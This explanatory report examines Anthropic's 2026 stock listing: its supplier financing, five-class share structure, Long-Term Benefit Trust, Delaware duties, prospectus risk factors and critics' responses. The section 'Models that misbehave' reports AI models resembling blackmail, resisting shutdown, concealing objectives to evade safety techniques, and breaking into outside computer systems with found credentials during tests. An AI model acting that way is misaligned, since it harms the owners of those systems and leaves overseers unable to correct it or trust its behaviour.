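At the end of September, Amazon held every Anthropic note outstanding, so Anthropic had apparently not yet paid any rent with Broadcom notes. If it starts to while its revenue is growing quickly, it may be keeping cash for other uses. If the balance of those notes rises while revenue stalls, that would be an early sign of trouble, because Broadcom would be reporting sales that customers are not paying for.

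Fuller disclosure by the suppliers would help more. Cape Fear Advisors identified 18 relationships between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and data-center hosts, and found that the two sides named each other in only four. Alphabet's filings refer to Anthropic only as "a private company". If suppliers published their sales to Anthropic and their purchases of Claude, investors could subtract both and see how much business remained.

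Anthropic could also publish how much of its revenue comes from companies that depend on its suppliers for funding, and whether its prices cover the full cost of serving customers. High sales would be strong evidence against the charge if prices cover that cost. Otherwise, it would be unclear how many customers would stay if the suppliers stopped investing and Anthropic had to charge more.

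## Who controls the company after the listing

The suppliers received non-voting stock for their $26 billion. The public's Class A shares carry votes, but too few to outvote the founders. According to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Class A shareholders will generally be unable to change the result of a stockholder vote. The founders do not have complete control, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects most of the board.

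### The five classes of stock

Anthropic has five classes of stock. Only two carry economic rights, meaning a claim on dividends and on the proceeds if the company is sold or closes.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the co-founders and other stockholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
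| T | The LTBT (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| F | The co-founders' company (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

The general vote covers most of what stockholders decide, including the election of directors the trust does not choose.

The seven co-founders control the Class F share through a company called the Founder LLC. The share's number of votes changes so that it always has 50.1% of the total, which means the founders keep their voting majority even when Anthropic sells stock and dilutes their ownership. For example, the Class F share would carry about 1,004 votes if there were 1,000 Class A shares, and about 2,008 if Anthropic then sold another 1,000.

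A majority of the founders decides how the LLC votes. If there is no majority, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before, and that the new ones were meant to protect them from outside stockholders' pressure.

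The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each. If all of Amazon's and Google's stock is Class N, there are about 8.6 billion Class A shares, and the founders hold roughly a fifth of them. Together with their Class F shares, this gives them close to 60% of the general vote. Rijo found that Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, under agreements the charities cannot revoke.

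Class N stock becomes Class A when it is sold to an outside buyer, and its new votes count as part of the same 49.9% of the total. If Amazon sold its shares to the public, other Class A holders would therefore have less voting power, while the Class F share would still have 50.1%.

Class E stock gives employees a vote on a few protected matters. According to Rijo, employees lose it if they join a competitor.

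### The trust and the board

Anthropic describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) as "an independent body of financially disinterested trustees". It has five seats, four of them filled in October. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who leads the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the newest, the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported his appointment five days before the public filing.

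According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the online forum LessWrong, the trustees serve one-year terms, and the existing trustees elect new ones, not the founders or stockholders.

The trust's main power is to elect and remove a majority of the directors. Before the listing, it chose four of the seven. Holders of common stock chose two, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and holders of preferred stock, the kind that private investors usually buy, chose one. Outside investors no longer have a seat of their own, because the trust and the Founder LLC can together elect every director.

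The trust's other powers are less clear. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust can block important decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) found that, according to the S-1, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Both accounts can be true if the trust blocks decisions through its directors. The charter in force before the listing required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. According to loops, this was presumably to give the trust's directors time to intervene.

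The trust's power also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, meaning that one person, group or organization holds more than half the votes for electing directors. A controlled company still needs an independent audit committee, but it may skip Nasdaq's usual requirements for a majority of independent directors and for independent committees on executive pay and board nominations. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, found that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and governance committee. She is the company's president and chairs its board, so she would not count as independent.

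### How the trust can be overruled

The power to overrule the trust has changed over time. Under an early charter, stockholders with 85% of the votes, not counting the trust's own stock, could change the terms of the trust's stock, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch. The terms could also change if separate groups of preferred stockholders approved, including 75% of the votes in one group.

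The charter of September 2026 had no such route. loops found that turning the trust's share into ordinary stock required the consent of the trust and of large majorities of several other classes. loops assumed that the trust agreement, then secret, let a large majority of stockholders dissolve the trust.

The listing gave insiders control of the company. Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The employees would presumably do so through their Class E votes. Outside investors cannot form a majority of the general vote while Class F exists, so they would need the founders' support for any change that depends on that vote.

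Anthropic published the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2 to its S-1. This answered an earlier complaint by loops and Bilanz that a body with so much power operated under undisclosed rules.

### What Delaware law asks of the directors

Delaware law gives the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) wide discretion to balance stockholders' interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. A balancing decision satisfies the directors' duties to the company and its stockholders if it is informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

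Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance. Someone harmed by an AI model may have other claims against Anthropic, but can't sue its directors for neglecting the company's public purpose. The stockholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At the offer price, 2% of Anthropic would be about 267 million shares worth $22 billion, while $2 million would be about 24,100 shares, so the listing made it far easier to bring such a case.

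PBCs must also report to stockholders on their public purpose at least every two years, and Anthropic plans to do so annually. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary by the trust, which lets the trustees speak publicly as well as vote.

Anthropic could give up its public benefit purpose. Since 2020, a Delaware public benefit corporation can become an ordinary corporation through a normal charter amendment, which takes a board proposal and a majority of the votes unless its charter requires more. At Anthropic, the trust's directors would have to support the change or be replaced, and the founders could block it.

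### How the powers would work in a dispute

Buying 30% of the Class A stock at the offer price would cost an investor about $215 billion and give them about 15% of the general vote (30% of 49.9%). The founders could still elect their candidates and reject any resolution the investor proposed. If the founders were deadlocked, the Class F votes would follow the Class A votes, and the investor's share of the vote would rise to 30%. Even then, the investor would have no say over the trust's directors.

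If the founders wanted to release a model that the trustees thought was too dangerous, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could go ahead unless the board stopped him. The trustees cannot give him orders, but they elect four of the seven directors, a majority that can block the release or dismiss him. If those four sided with him, the trustees could replace them.

This could take longer than releasing a model. A vacancy would also weaken the trust's position. When loops described the structure in October, one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since May, leaving three directors on each side. Under the charter at that time, the chief executive generally broke ties. The founders could not use their 50.1% to remove the trust's directors, but they could ask employees to help them overrule the trust. The board has the formal power to decide, but the founders can act faster.

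The Class F share disappears if the LLC has fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Until then, the remaining founders can keep the full 50.1% of the vote as others leave. With three founders left, any two could decide how to vote the share.

After Class F disappears, Class A holders would control the general vote. The board would have three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, so investors could replace only some directors each year. Companies once commonly used this structure to resist hostile takeovers, but most large US companies now elect all directors annually. Even if investors won every seat open to them, they would still have a minority of the board, because the trust's share does not expire. Mowshowitz therefore expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

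Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust loses its Class T stock. Even if the stock passed to someone with no commitment to the company's public benefit purpose, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on that purpose.

Suppose a rival offers $125 a share, about 50% more than the IPO price. A merger needs the approval of both the board and stockholders, so either the trust's directors or the founders could block it. The rival could instead buy Class A shares directly from their owners, but even with all of them it would have only 49.9% of the general vote and no power over most board seats.

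Unlike the trustees, the founders would have a financial incentive to support a sale, since their own shares would gain about $70 billion. Delaware courts generally expect directors who sell control of an ordinary company to seek the best price they reasonably can. Directors of a public benefit corporation can also consider its purpose, but courts have had little opportunity to decide how much money directors may turn down for that purpose.

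If the board held back a model for six months over safety concerns and Anthropic lost $10 billion in sales, an investor with $2 million of stock could sue. A Delaware court would examine how the directors made the decision. If they had studied the risks, considered the cost to stockholders and had no personal conflict, the investor would very probably lose. The case would be stronger if the directors had ignored the cost altogether or had been protecting another business of their own.

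Delaware also lets companies shield directors from paying damages for failing to strike the balance, so an investor who won might get only a court order. A stockholder who instead thought Anthropic had released a model recklessly would face the same test and would probably lose too. Investors could sue separately, without meeting the $2 million threshold, if the company had misled them about its plans.

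### Whether anyone can hold the founders to account

Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, stressed that nobody can outvote the seven founders. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. If all seven do, they will still control more than half of the general vote while owning about 2.5% of the company's current shares. Lichtenberg calculated that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say in the Class F vote.

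Critics of such arrangements argue that people who control a company should bear the financial cost of their mistakes. The founders will bear less of that cost as they give away their shares. They will also face neither removal by stockholders nor the usual threat of a takeover. Family ties add to the concern, because one sibling is chief executive and the other chairs the board.

Anthropic argues that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Outside stockholders might press the company to put profit first, and AI could be dangerous enough for that to harm everyone. The argument depends heavily on the founders' judgment staying good, and most stockholders will be unable to act if it doesn't.

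Extra votes for founders are also common. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to data from Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cited. Ritter found that among technology companies that have gone public since 1980, those with more than one class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This is weak evidence that founder control helps, because founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand it.

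Anthropic's founders have less power than many other founders. They must agree among themselves, and they elect only a minority of directors, whereas Mark Zuckerberg alone holds a majority of the votes at Meta and can elect its whole board. But this arrangement limits Anthropic's founders only if the trust is willing to use its power.

In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation could lead some investors to pay less for the stock. Demand was strong enough for Anthropic to price its shares above the range despite any such discount. Investors may have accepted the structure or wanted the shares enough to overlook it.

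### Whether the trust is strong enough

The opposite criticism is that the trust looks powerful but would struggle to stop the founders. Its trustees do not run the company, and they depend on directors to act for them. The people who can overrule the trustees are the founders they are supposed to check and employees who work for those founders. Many employees also own a lot of stock, so a decision that cost the company money would cost them too. Since employees who join a rival lose their Class E stock, some of the best-informed critics would have no vote.

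Mowshowitz also doubted the trustees' fitness for the job, describing the LTBT as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it wants the trust to have, but the four trustees in October were known for work in global health, foreign policy, economics and physics. Stubbs has useful experience advising the government on national security as a member of JASON, a group of scientists, but has not made a career in AI safety.

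The trust's defenders can point out that choosing most of a board is a much stronger power than giving advice, because directors can hire experts, demand information from management and replace the chief executive. Both members of the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee in October, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell, were directors the trust had chosen. Trustees may not need technical expertise if they can pick directors who know how to get it.

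Some way to overrule the trust is also defensible. Its trustees choose their own successors and answer to no electorate, so without an override a few people could take the company in a bad direction and nobody could stop them. Requiring employees' support makes an override harder for the founders, who would have to persuade people who know the company well, many of whom joined because of its mission. A public fight with the trust could also damage the company's reputation.

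Still, the wrong people hold the override if the main danger is that the founders and employees become too attached to growth. Both groups gain from a higher share price, while the trustees do not. The trust would be a stronger check on the founders and employees if an outside body, such as a court or a second independent board, had a say in any override.

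## What the prospectus says about the dangers of AI

Anthropic justifies its unusual system of control by pointing to the dangers of AI, which it described to investors mainly in the "Risk Factors" section of its prospectus. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that this section took up 93 of the 335 pages in the October filing. SpaceX used 38 of more than 250 pages for its own risk factors.

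### How much weight a risk factor bears

A risk factor describes something that could make an investment in the company lose money. SEC rules require a company to include the important ones in its prospectus. They do not require it to estimate how likely each one is, so "could" may introduce a remote possibility or something the company half expects.

Lawyers write risk factors broadly because an extra warning costs almost nothing and can prevent an expensive lawsuit. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an IPO can sue if the registration statement was wrong about something important or was misleading because it left out a fact. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

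If Anthropic had concealed a serious safety problem and its shares fell to $50 when the news came out, buyers could claim up to $33 for each share they had bought at $83. For all 1.127 billion shares in the offering, that would be about $37 billion, less any part of the fall that Anthropic could prove had other causes. Its directors and banks could also be liable unless they had investigated properly.

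Clear warnings also help a company defend its optimistic statements in court. In 1995 Congress gave listed companies extra legal protection for their forecasts but excluded IPOs, so a company going public relies more heavily on its warnings.

For these reasons, the number of Anthropic's warnings and their dramatic tone are weak evidence of what its leaders expect. Their public statements are a better guide. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. After saying that in public, he could hardly have left the subject out of the prospectus.

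Risk factors that describe past events deserve more weight, because a company can be sued for presenting something as only a possibility after it has happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court let Facebook's shareholders pursue such a claim over the misuse of users' data. Several of Anthropic's warnings about AI describe things its models have already done.

### The founders' letter and the warning of catastrophe

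The filing also contains a letter from the founders to prospective shareholders, which is more hopeful than the risk factors. "To build AI is to harness cognition itself," they wrote, and they acknowledged that people could use such a powerful technology for harm as well as good. They said they founded Anthropic largely to help the world gain the benefits of AI and avoid its dangers. In another passage of the filing, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic files for IPO as it competes for AI dominance* (2026), the company called the spread of AI "one of the largest opportunities in history".

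In the prospectus's risk factors, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if it was misused, weaponized or replicated, or could act with a high degree of autonomy. Nolan found that the company also acknowledged that people "within our organization" share this concern.

The extinction warning does little to help investors choose shares, since a catastrophe on that scale would wipe out every other investment too. Smaller accidents matter more to the share price. Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving any company's advanced AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation, so it could lose business because of a rival's mistake.

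Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more damage than any single insurer, or possibly even the whole insurance industry, could pay for.

### Models that misbehave

AI researchers call a model misaligned when it pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Anthropic warned that misaligned or self-preserving systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) says the company disclosed that AI models, including its own, had shown behavior resembling blackmail and tried to resist being shut down.

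The prospectus also reported four actual incidents. During tests of their hacking skills, four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real computer systems. One model used a password it had found to get administrator access, then collected more login details, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information.

Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. That makes the incidents less alarming as signs of hostile intent, but it also means a model can break into a stranger's computer while trying to complete an assigned task. The tests were meant to measure a dangerous ability safely, but Anthropic failed to contain it on these occasions.

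Anthropic expects such behavior to become harder to catch. It said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". Models could also do more work on their own than human reviewers can check.

Anthropic is exposed to the risk of misaligned models because Claude writes a large and growing part of its code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in the training of later models. For example, if Anthropic used a flawed model to test its successor, the tests might miss the same flaw in the new model.

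### Misuse by people

A model can also do harm by following instructions. The prospectus lists malware, phishing (tricking people into revealing passwords) and attacks on infrastructure among the ways people could misuse Claude. Anthropic noted that attackers had already used AI to find software vulnerabilities and evade detection in high-profile cyberattacks. It warned that misuse in biology could do even greater harm.

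Ortutay connected these warnings to Anthropic's disclosure in September that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. The blocked attempts show that some of the people Anthropic warns about already use its products, but they are little help in estimating how many others the company failed to notice.

Anthropic also warned that authoritarian governments could use AI to watch and suppress their citizens, and that widespread use of AI could concentrate wealth and power within and between countries. These harms could come from AI that works as its makers intended, so better alignment alone would not prevent them.

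### AI that speeds up AI research

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, with each generation speeding up the next. Suppose a company needs 12 months to develop a new model, and each model halves the time needed for the one after it. The next three models would take 12, 6 and 3 months, so the company would have all three after 21 months instead of 36.

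Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement, also called "closing the loop", as a business aim. Mowshowitz found that it is the core of the plan in the October filing, and that Anthropic said it would lose to its rivals without closing the loop. A company that does so first could improve its models faster than competitors with similar numbers of researchers and chips.

Anthropic also warns in the filing that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". In the example above, three months of safety testing would take up a quarter of the first development period and all of the third, so the company would have to test faster, test less or wait.

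Rijo quoted a new passage from the 2 November amendment, in which Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The company based this on internal estimates and its expectations for future models, and did not claim to have met the definition already.

The definition comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's rules linking safeguards to what its models can do. The threshold is roughly a doubling of the pace of progress. *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an outside summary, describes it as compressing two years of progress into one.

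The words "attributable to AI" make this threshold harder to reach and to measure. If research went twice as fast partly because Anthropic had bought more chips, only part of the increase would count. To measure that part, the company has to estimate how fast its researchers would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe directly.

Writing most of a company's code is also not enough by itself. Suppose a research project consists of half writing code and half waiting for experiments to finish. If AI wrote all the code instantly, the pace would only just double. To speed the project up further, AI would also have to choose better experiments or make them run faster.

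The sentence in the amendment could attract investors as well as worry them, since Anthropic was announcing that it might be close to a central goal of its business. The company therefore had a motive to exaggerate. But it was legally responsible for the statement, and withholding estimates that supported it would also have been risky. This makes the sentence good evidence of what Anthropic believed, though its estimates could still be wrong.

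### What the policy requires at the threshold

Rijo explained that meeting the threshold would trigger extra safety rules. Those rules leave Anthropic a lot of discretion. The version in force during the offering, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It provides for a safety roadmap, Risk Reports on the dangers of the company's models, and reviews of those reports by outside experts. When a new model is significantly more capable than those in the last report, Anthropic must publicly explain how that changes the risks.

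Earlier, stricter versions of the policy committed Anthropic not to train or release models above certain capability levels until it had suitable safeguards. The company abandoned that approach in version 3. Fortune (2026) quoted Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if the company stopped training models while its competitors continued.

The new policy commits Anthropic to openness and to matching its rivals' safety efforts, but Fortune judged that the company's own rules now constrain it much less. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that flexibility is the policy's basic design principle. Meeting the threshold is therefore more likely to lead to new reports and safeguards than to an automatic halt.

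Anthropic had considered a broader slowdown, which Amodei called "pacing the frontier". Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the company would accept outside evaluators working inside it but would take the other steps only if the whole industry did. In June, Anthropic had announced plans to convene policymakers, researchers and civil society groups to discuss recursive self-improvement. Fortune reported that the company thought time for such discussions was running short. Five months later, Anthropic told investors that the threshold might be imminent.

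### What safety may cost stockholders

Anthropic warned that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors and reduce its revenue growth. As an example, it said it had delayed pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, by more than a month while it improved its defenses against model theft (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*, 2026).

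Anthropic was protecting the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it behaves. Someone who stole them could remove the model's safeguards and run it without paying Anthropic. The delay therefore protected the company's property as well as the public, and commercial reasons alone would have justified some of its cost.

In an essay on 30 November, after the shares had begun trading, Amodei said Anthropic had delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was to improve the security of Anthropic's weights and the model's alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. Amodei said no particular incident had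 prompted this.

This may be the delay that Anthropic had disclosed to investors, since the length and one of the reasons match. If so, buyers in the IPO could have known about it three weeks before they paid for their shares. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reported it on the day of the October filing. The reassignment of staff appears to be a further cost, and Anthropic had told stockholders in the prospectus to expect decisions of this kind.

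Stricter enforcement of its rules could cost Anthropic some of the roughly $2 billion in revenue that came from customers who broke them in the first nine months of 2026. The prospectus also warns that the directors' duty to balance profit against other interests could lower the value of Class A shares.

Anthropic also told investors that its success depends on having the best models, and that the models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Stockholders could therefore lose money if Anthropic is too cautious and falls behind, or if it hurries and causes an accident. The warnings do not commit the company to a particular balance between caution and speed.

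### The dispute with the government

Anthropic's public positions on how people should use AI have also put it in conflict with the US government. The company refused to let its models be used for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology.

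The Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". The government normally reserves this label for suppliers that a hostile power might use for spying or sabotage. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In August a federal district court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided panel of a federal appeals court upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

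In the prospectus, Anthropic warned that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" even if the company wins. Customers might delay purchases, buy from someone else or demand extra protection in their contracts. A business that sells to the military, for example, might avoid Claude in case the government objects.

Nolan also listed possible nationalization and damage to Amodei's reputation among the prospectus's most striking risks. Amodei's warnings about AI help Anthropic present itself as the responsible choice for business customers, but they could also encourage a government to regulate the company more strictly or to decide that such a dangerous technology should not be privately owned.

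### How the warnings changed between versions

Most of the warnings about AI predate the public filing. In September, Reuters saw a confidential draft that already had about 80 pages on risks, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026). The 26 October version contained the warning of existential risk, the incidents involving four models and the delay in training.

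The passage about the RSP threshold was the main addition in the 2 November amendment. Rijo described the amendment as mainly an update of the accounts, which suggests that Anthropic added the passage because its own estimates had changed. SEC staff could also have asked for it. Their comment letters, once published, may show whether they did.

Nolan reported a statement on this subject as new on 10 November, but it may be the same passage, which had been public for eight days by then. The 10 November amendment was the first with a price range, so many investors probably read it more closely than earlier versions.

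The cover of Anthropic's 17 November filing describes the company's public purpose and its commitment to AI safety in the same words as the October cover.

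## How AI safety writers read the filing

On 28 October, two days after Anthropic made its prospectus public, Mowshowitz posted ten takeaways. The first was a complaint that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treated alignment as an ordinary problem. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes a line that fits this description. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic "if not developed and deployed responsibly", without naming anyone who might be irresponsible.

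Mowshowitz thought Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible, and so played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. Investors could easily learn about the danger elsewhere, since Dario Amodei had publicly given odds that AI destroys humanity. They had no comparable figure for what safety might cost them, so the charge that Anthropic played down its willingness to pay is more serious.

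Mowshowitz read the filing as showing that Anthropic is staking its business on recursive self-improvement and will not slow down unless its rivals do, which leaves it little room to stop even if its own researchers are alarmed. He also did not expect the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) to act as a safety body.

### The MisAnthropic Statement and the resignations

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, criticized Anthropic more harshly in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), published on 18 November, the day before trading began. The piece announced *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI even as the company warns that such AI could escape human control. They also accuse it of weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for self-serving regulation and using "safety branding" to attract investors.

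More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), in the center's own newsletter. They included the Nobel Prize-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) also highlights Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, a leading voice of a movement that wants AI to develop faster. Some signatories run other AI companies.

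People with such different aims can agree that Anthropic doesn't deserve its reputation without agreeing on what it should do instead, and the statement proposes no specific measure. Its charge about safety pledges is well founded, because Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop training models when its safeguards were inadequate for them. But the company did so before selling any shares to the public, so the statement is better evidence about the race between AI companies than about the effects of a listing.

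*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described a company losing allies that had helped to make it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months, and that some argued it had pushed the whole industry closer to recursive self-improvement. On the day of the market debut, Jacob Coxon, a former employee who had resigned over AI safety, spoke outside the San Francisco headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement.

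A resignation is stronger evidence than a signature because employees who leave normally forfeit their unvested stock. But those who left made up their minds before Anthropic had public stockholders.

### Whether a listing adds pressure

Critics of the listing itself argue that selling shares to the public adds pressure for growth and that Anthropic's structure does not keep that pressure out. They conclude that this pressure will change what the company trains and releases, and when.

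Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that if Anthropic makes a decision for safety reasons that hurts its profits, the share price will react and investors will have a reason to pressure the company.

Employees also have money at stake. NPR put the combined equity of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. A 10% fall in the share price would cost the average employee more than $4 million. Many hold much less than the average, but still enough to influence how they feel about a delay.

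Employees already held stock before the listing, and its value rose several times over while Anthropic was private. The listing gave them a price they can check every day and a market to sell in. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. The money may even free some of them to speak up, since someone with a few million dollars in the bank can better afford to quarrel with an employer or quit.

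Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expected the new wealth to change the company's culture by raising "the temperature and egos and sense of stakes". In *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) worried instead that many of the newly rich employees follow or sympathize with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to find the best ways of helping others. If Shultz is right about their beliefs, some of them may care less about the share price than their holdings suggest.

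Anthropic's computing contracts probably put more pressure on it than its new stockholders do, and it would have to pay for them even if it had not listed. The share sale eased this pressure for a while, although Anthropic was not short of cash beforehand. By Mowshowitz's count, it still had about $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

Competition also puts pressure on companies that have not listed. OpenAI has delayed its own IPO, yet NPR reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the rivalry between AI developers as a "race dynamic in the fog of war". The first step of the critics' argument is correct, but Anthropic would have faced much of the same pressure as a private company.

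### Whether the structure keeps the pressure out

In *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, Tangermann (2026) wrote that a listed Anthropic would be beholden to its shareholders "first and foremost". That overstates their power, because public shareholders cannot outvote the founders, and Anthropic's directors need not put profit first, since it is a public benefit corporation.

The legal form matters most when someone offers a lot of money for the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, used Twitter as an example in Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Even if Twitter's directors had thought in 2022 that Elon Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duties, because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. A public benefit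 charter is meant to avoid that situation.

The charter lets directors put safety ahead of profit, but it rarely forces them to. Kreps told Ortutay that the real test would come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Anthropic's purpose has legal force, unlike the motto "Don't Be Evil", which Google featured in its prospectus when it went public in 2004.

Stockholder lawsuits are unlikely to push the company far in either direction, because courts will usually defer to the directors. A suit could still take up time and embarrass the company.

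The structure is weaker against pressure from inside. Tallarita warned that in a fight over whether to delay a model for more tests, the founders and employees could "ally against the trustee". According to NPR, dissolving the trust requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of stockholders with voting rights. A single founder could therefore block the dissolution, so an override is harder than Tallarita's warning alone might suggest.

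Others doubted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) would offer much resistance. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had no strong hopes for it as a key part of the company's governance after the listing. A former employee did not believe it had "any meaningful power". Tangermann took both comments from interviews in The Verge, where law professor Ann Lipton also said that people must simply decide whether they trust the founders and the LTBT to balance society's interests.

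AI safety writers had little record by which to judge the trust. Kingston, a business ethics professor, noted in an online discussion that directors appointed by the trust first became a majority of the board in April 2026. That working majority lasted only a few weeks because a vacancy opened in May.

Anthropic's structure therefore protects it well from outside investors' votes, and the second step of the critics' argument is weakest on this point. But people inside the company still have reasons to care about the share price. Anthropic pays its staff partly in stock and may want to sell more shares to fund its contracts, so a long fall in the price would make both hiring and raising money harder. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but each would still keep about $4 billion.

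### Whether the pressure would change decisions

Releasing a model late can lose Anthropic sales, and the stock market can magnify the loss. At the offer price, investors valued Anthropic at about 19 times its October run-rate revenue on a fully diluted basis. If a delay permanently reduced yearly revenue by $1 billion, the same multiple would imply that the company was worth about $19 billion less. If customers only waited a few weeks and then bought the new model, the company's value should hardly change. The effect therefore depends largely on whether investors expect rivals to win customers during the delay.

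The best evidence that pressure can change Anthropic's safety decisions comes from before the listing, when the company dropped its commitment to stop training because competitors would carry on. This supports the third step in the critics' argument, but competition was enough to cause the change without any public stockholders.

### The case for a public Anthropic

A listing could also benefit safety. Anthropic is legally liable for what it tells investors, so it has a strong reason to be accurate about incidents involving its models and about how close it is to dramatically faster AI research. As a listed company, it must also keep reporting to investors.

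This duty covers only what matters to investors, so Anthropic has to disclose a danger to people outside the company only if it could also affect the business. Fear of lawsuits also encourages the guarded language that Mowshowitz disliked.

The money is another possible benefit, because a company with plenty of cash can survive a delay that might ruin a poorer one. At the Nasdaq ceremony on 19 November, Amodei said the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control. He added that it would not bend to business or political pressure, and that its improved finances would strengthen its resolve.

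Whether it is good for Anthropic to stay at the front of the field is more controversial. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defended a strategy called the "Race to the Top", in which a leading company adopts good safety practices and competitors copy them. He gave the example of hiring, where Anthropic asks recruits who chose it for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He said those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this.

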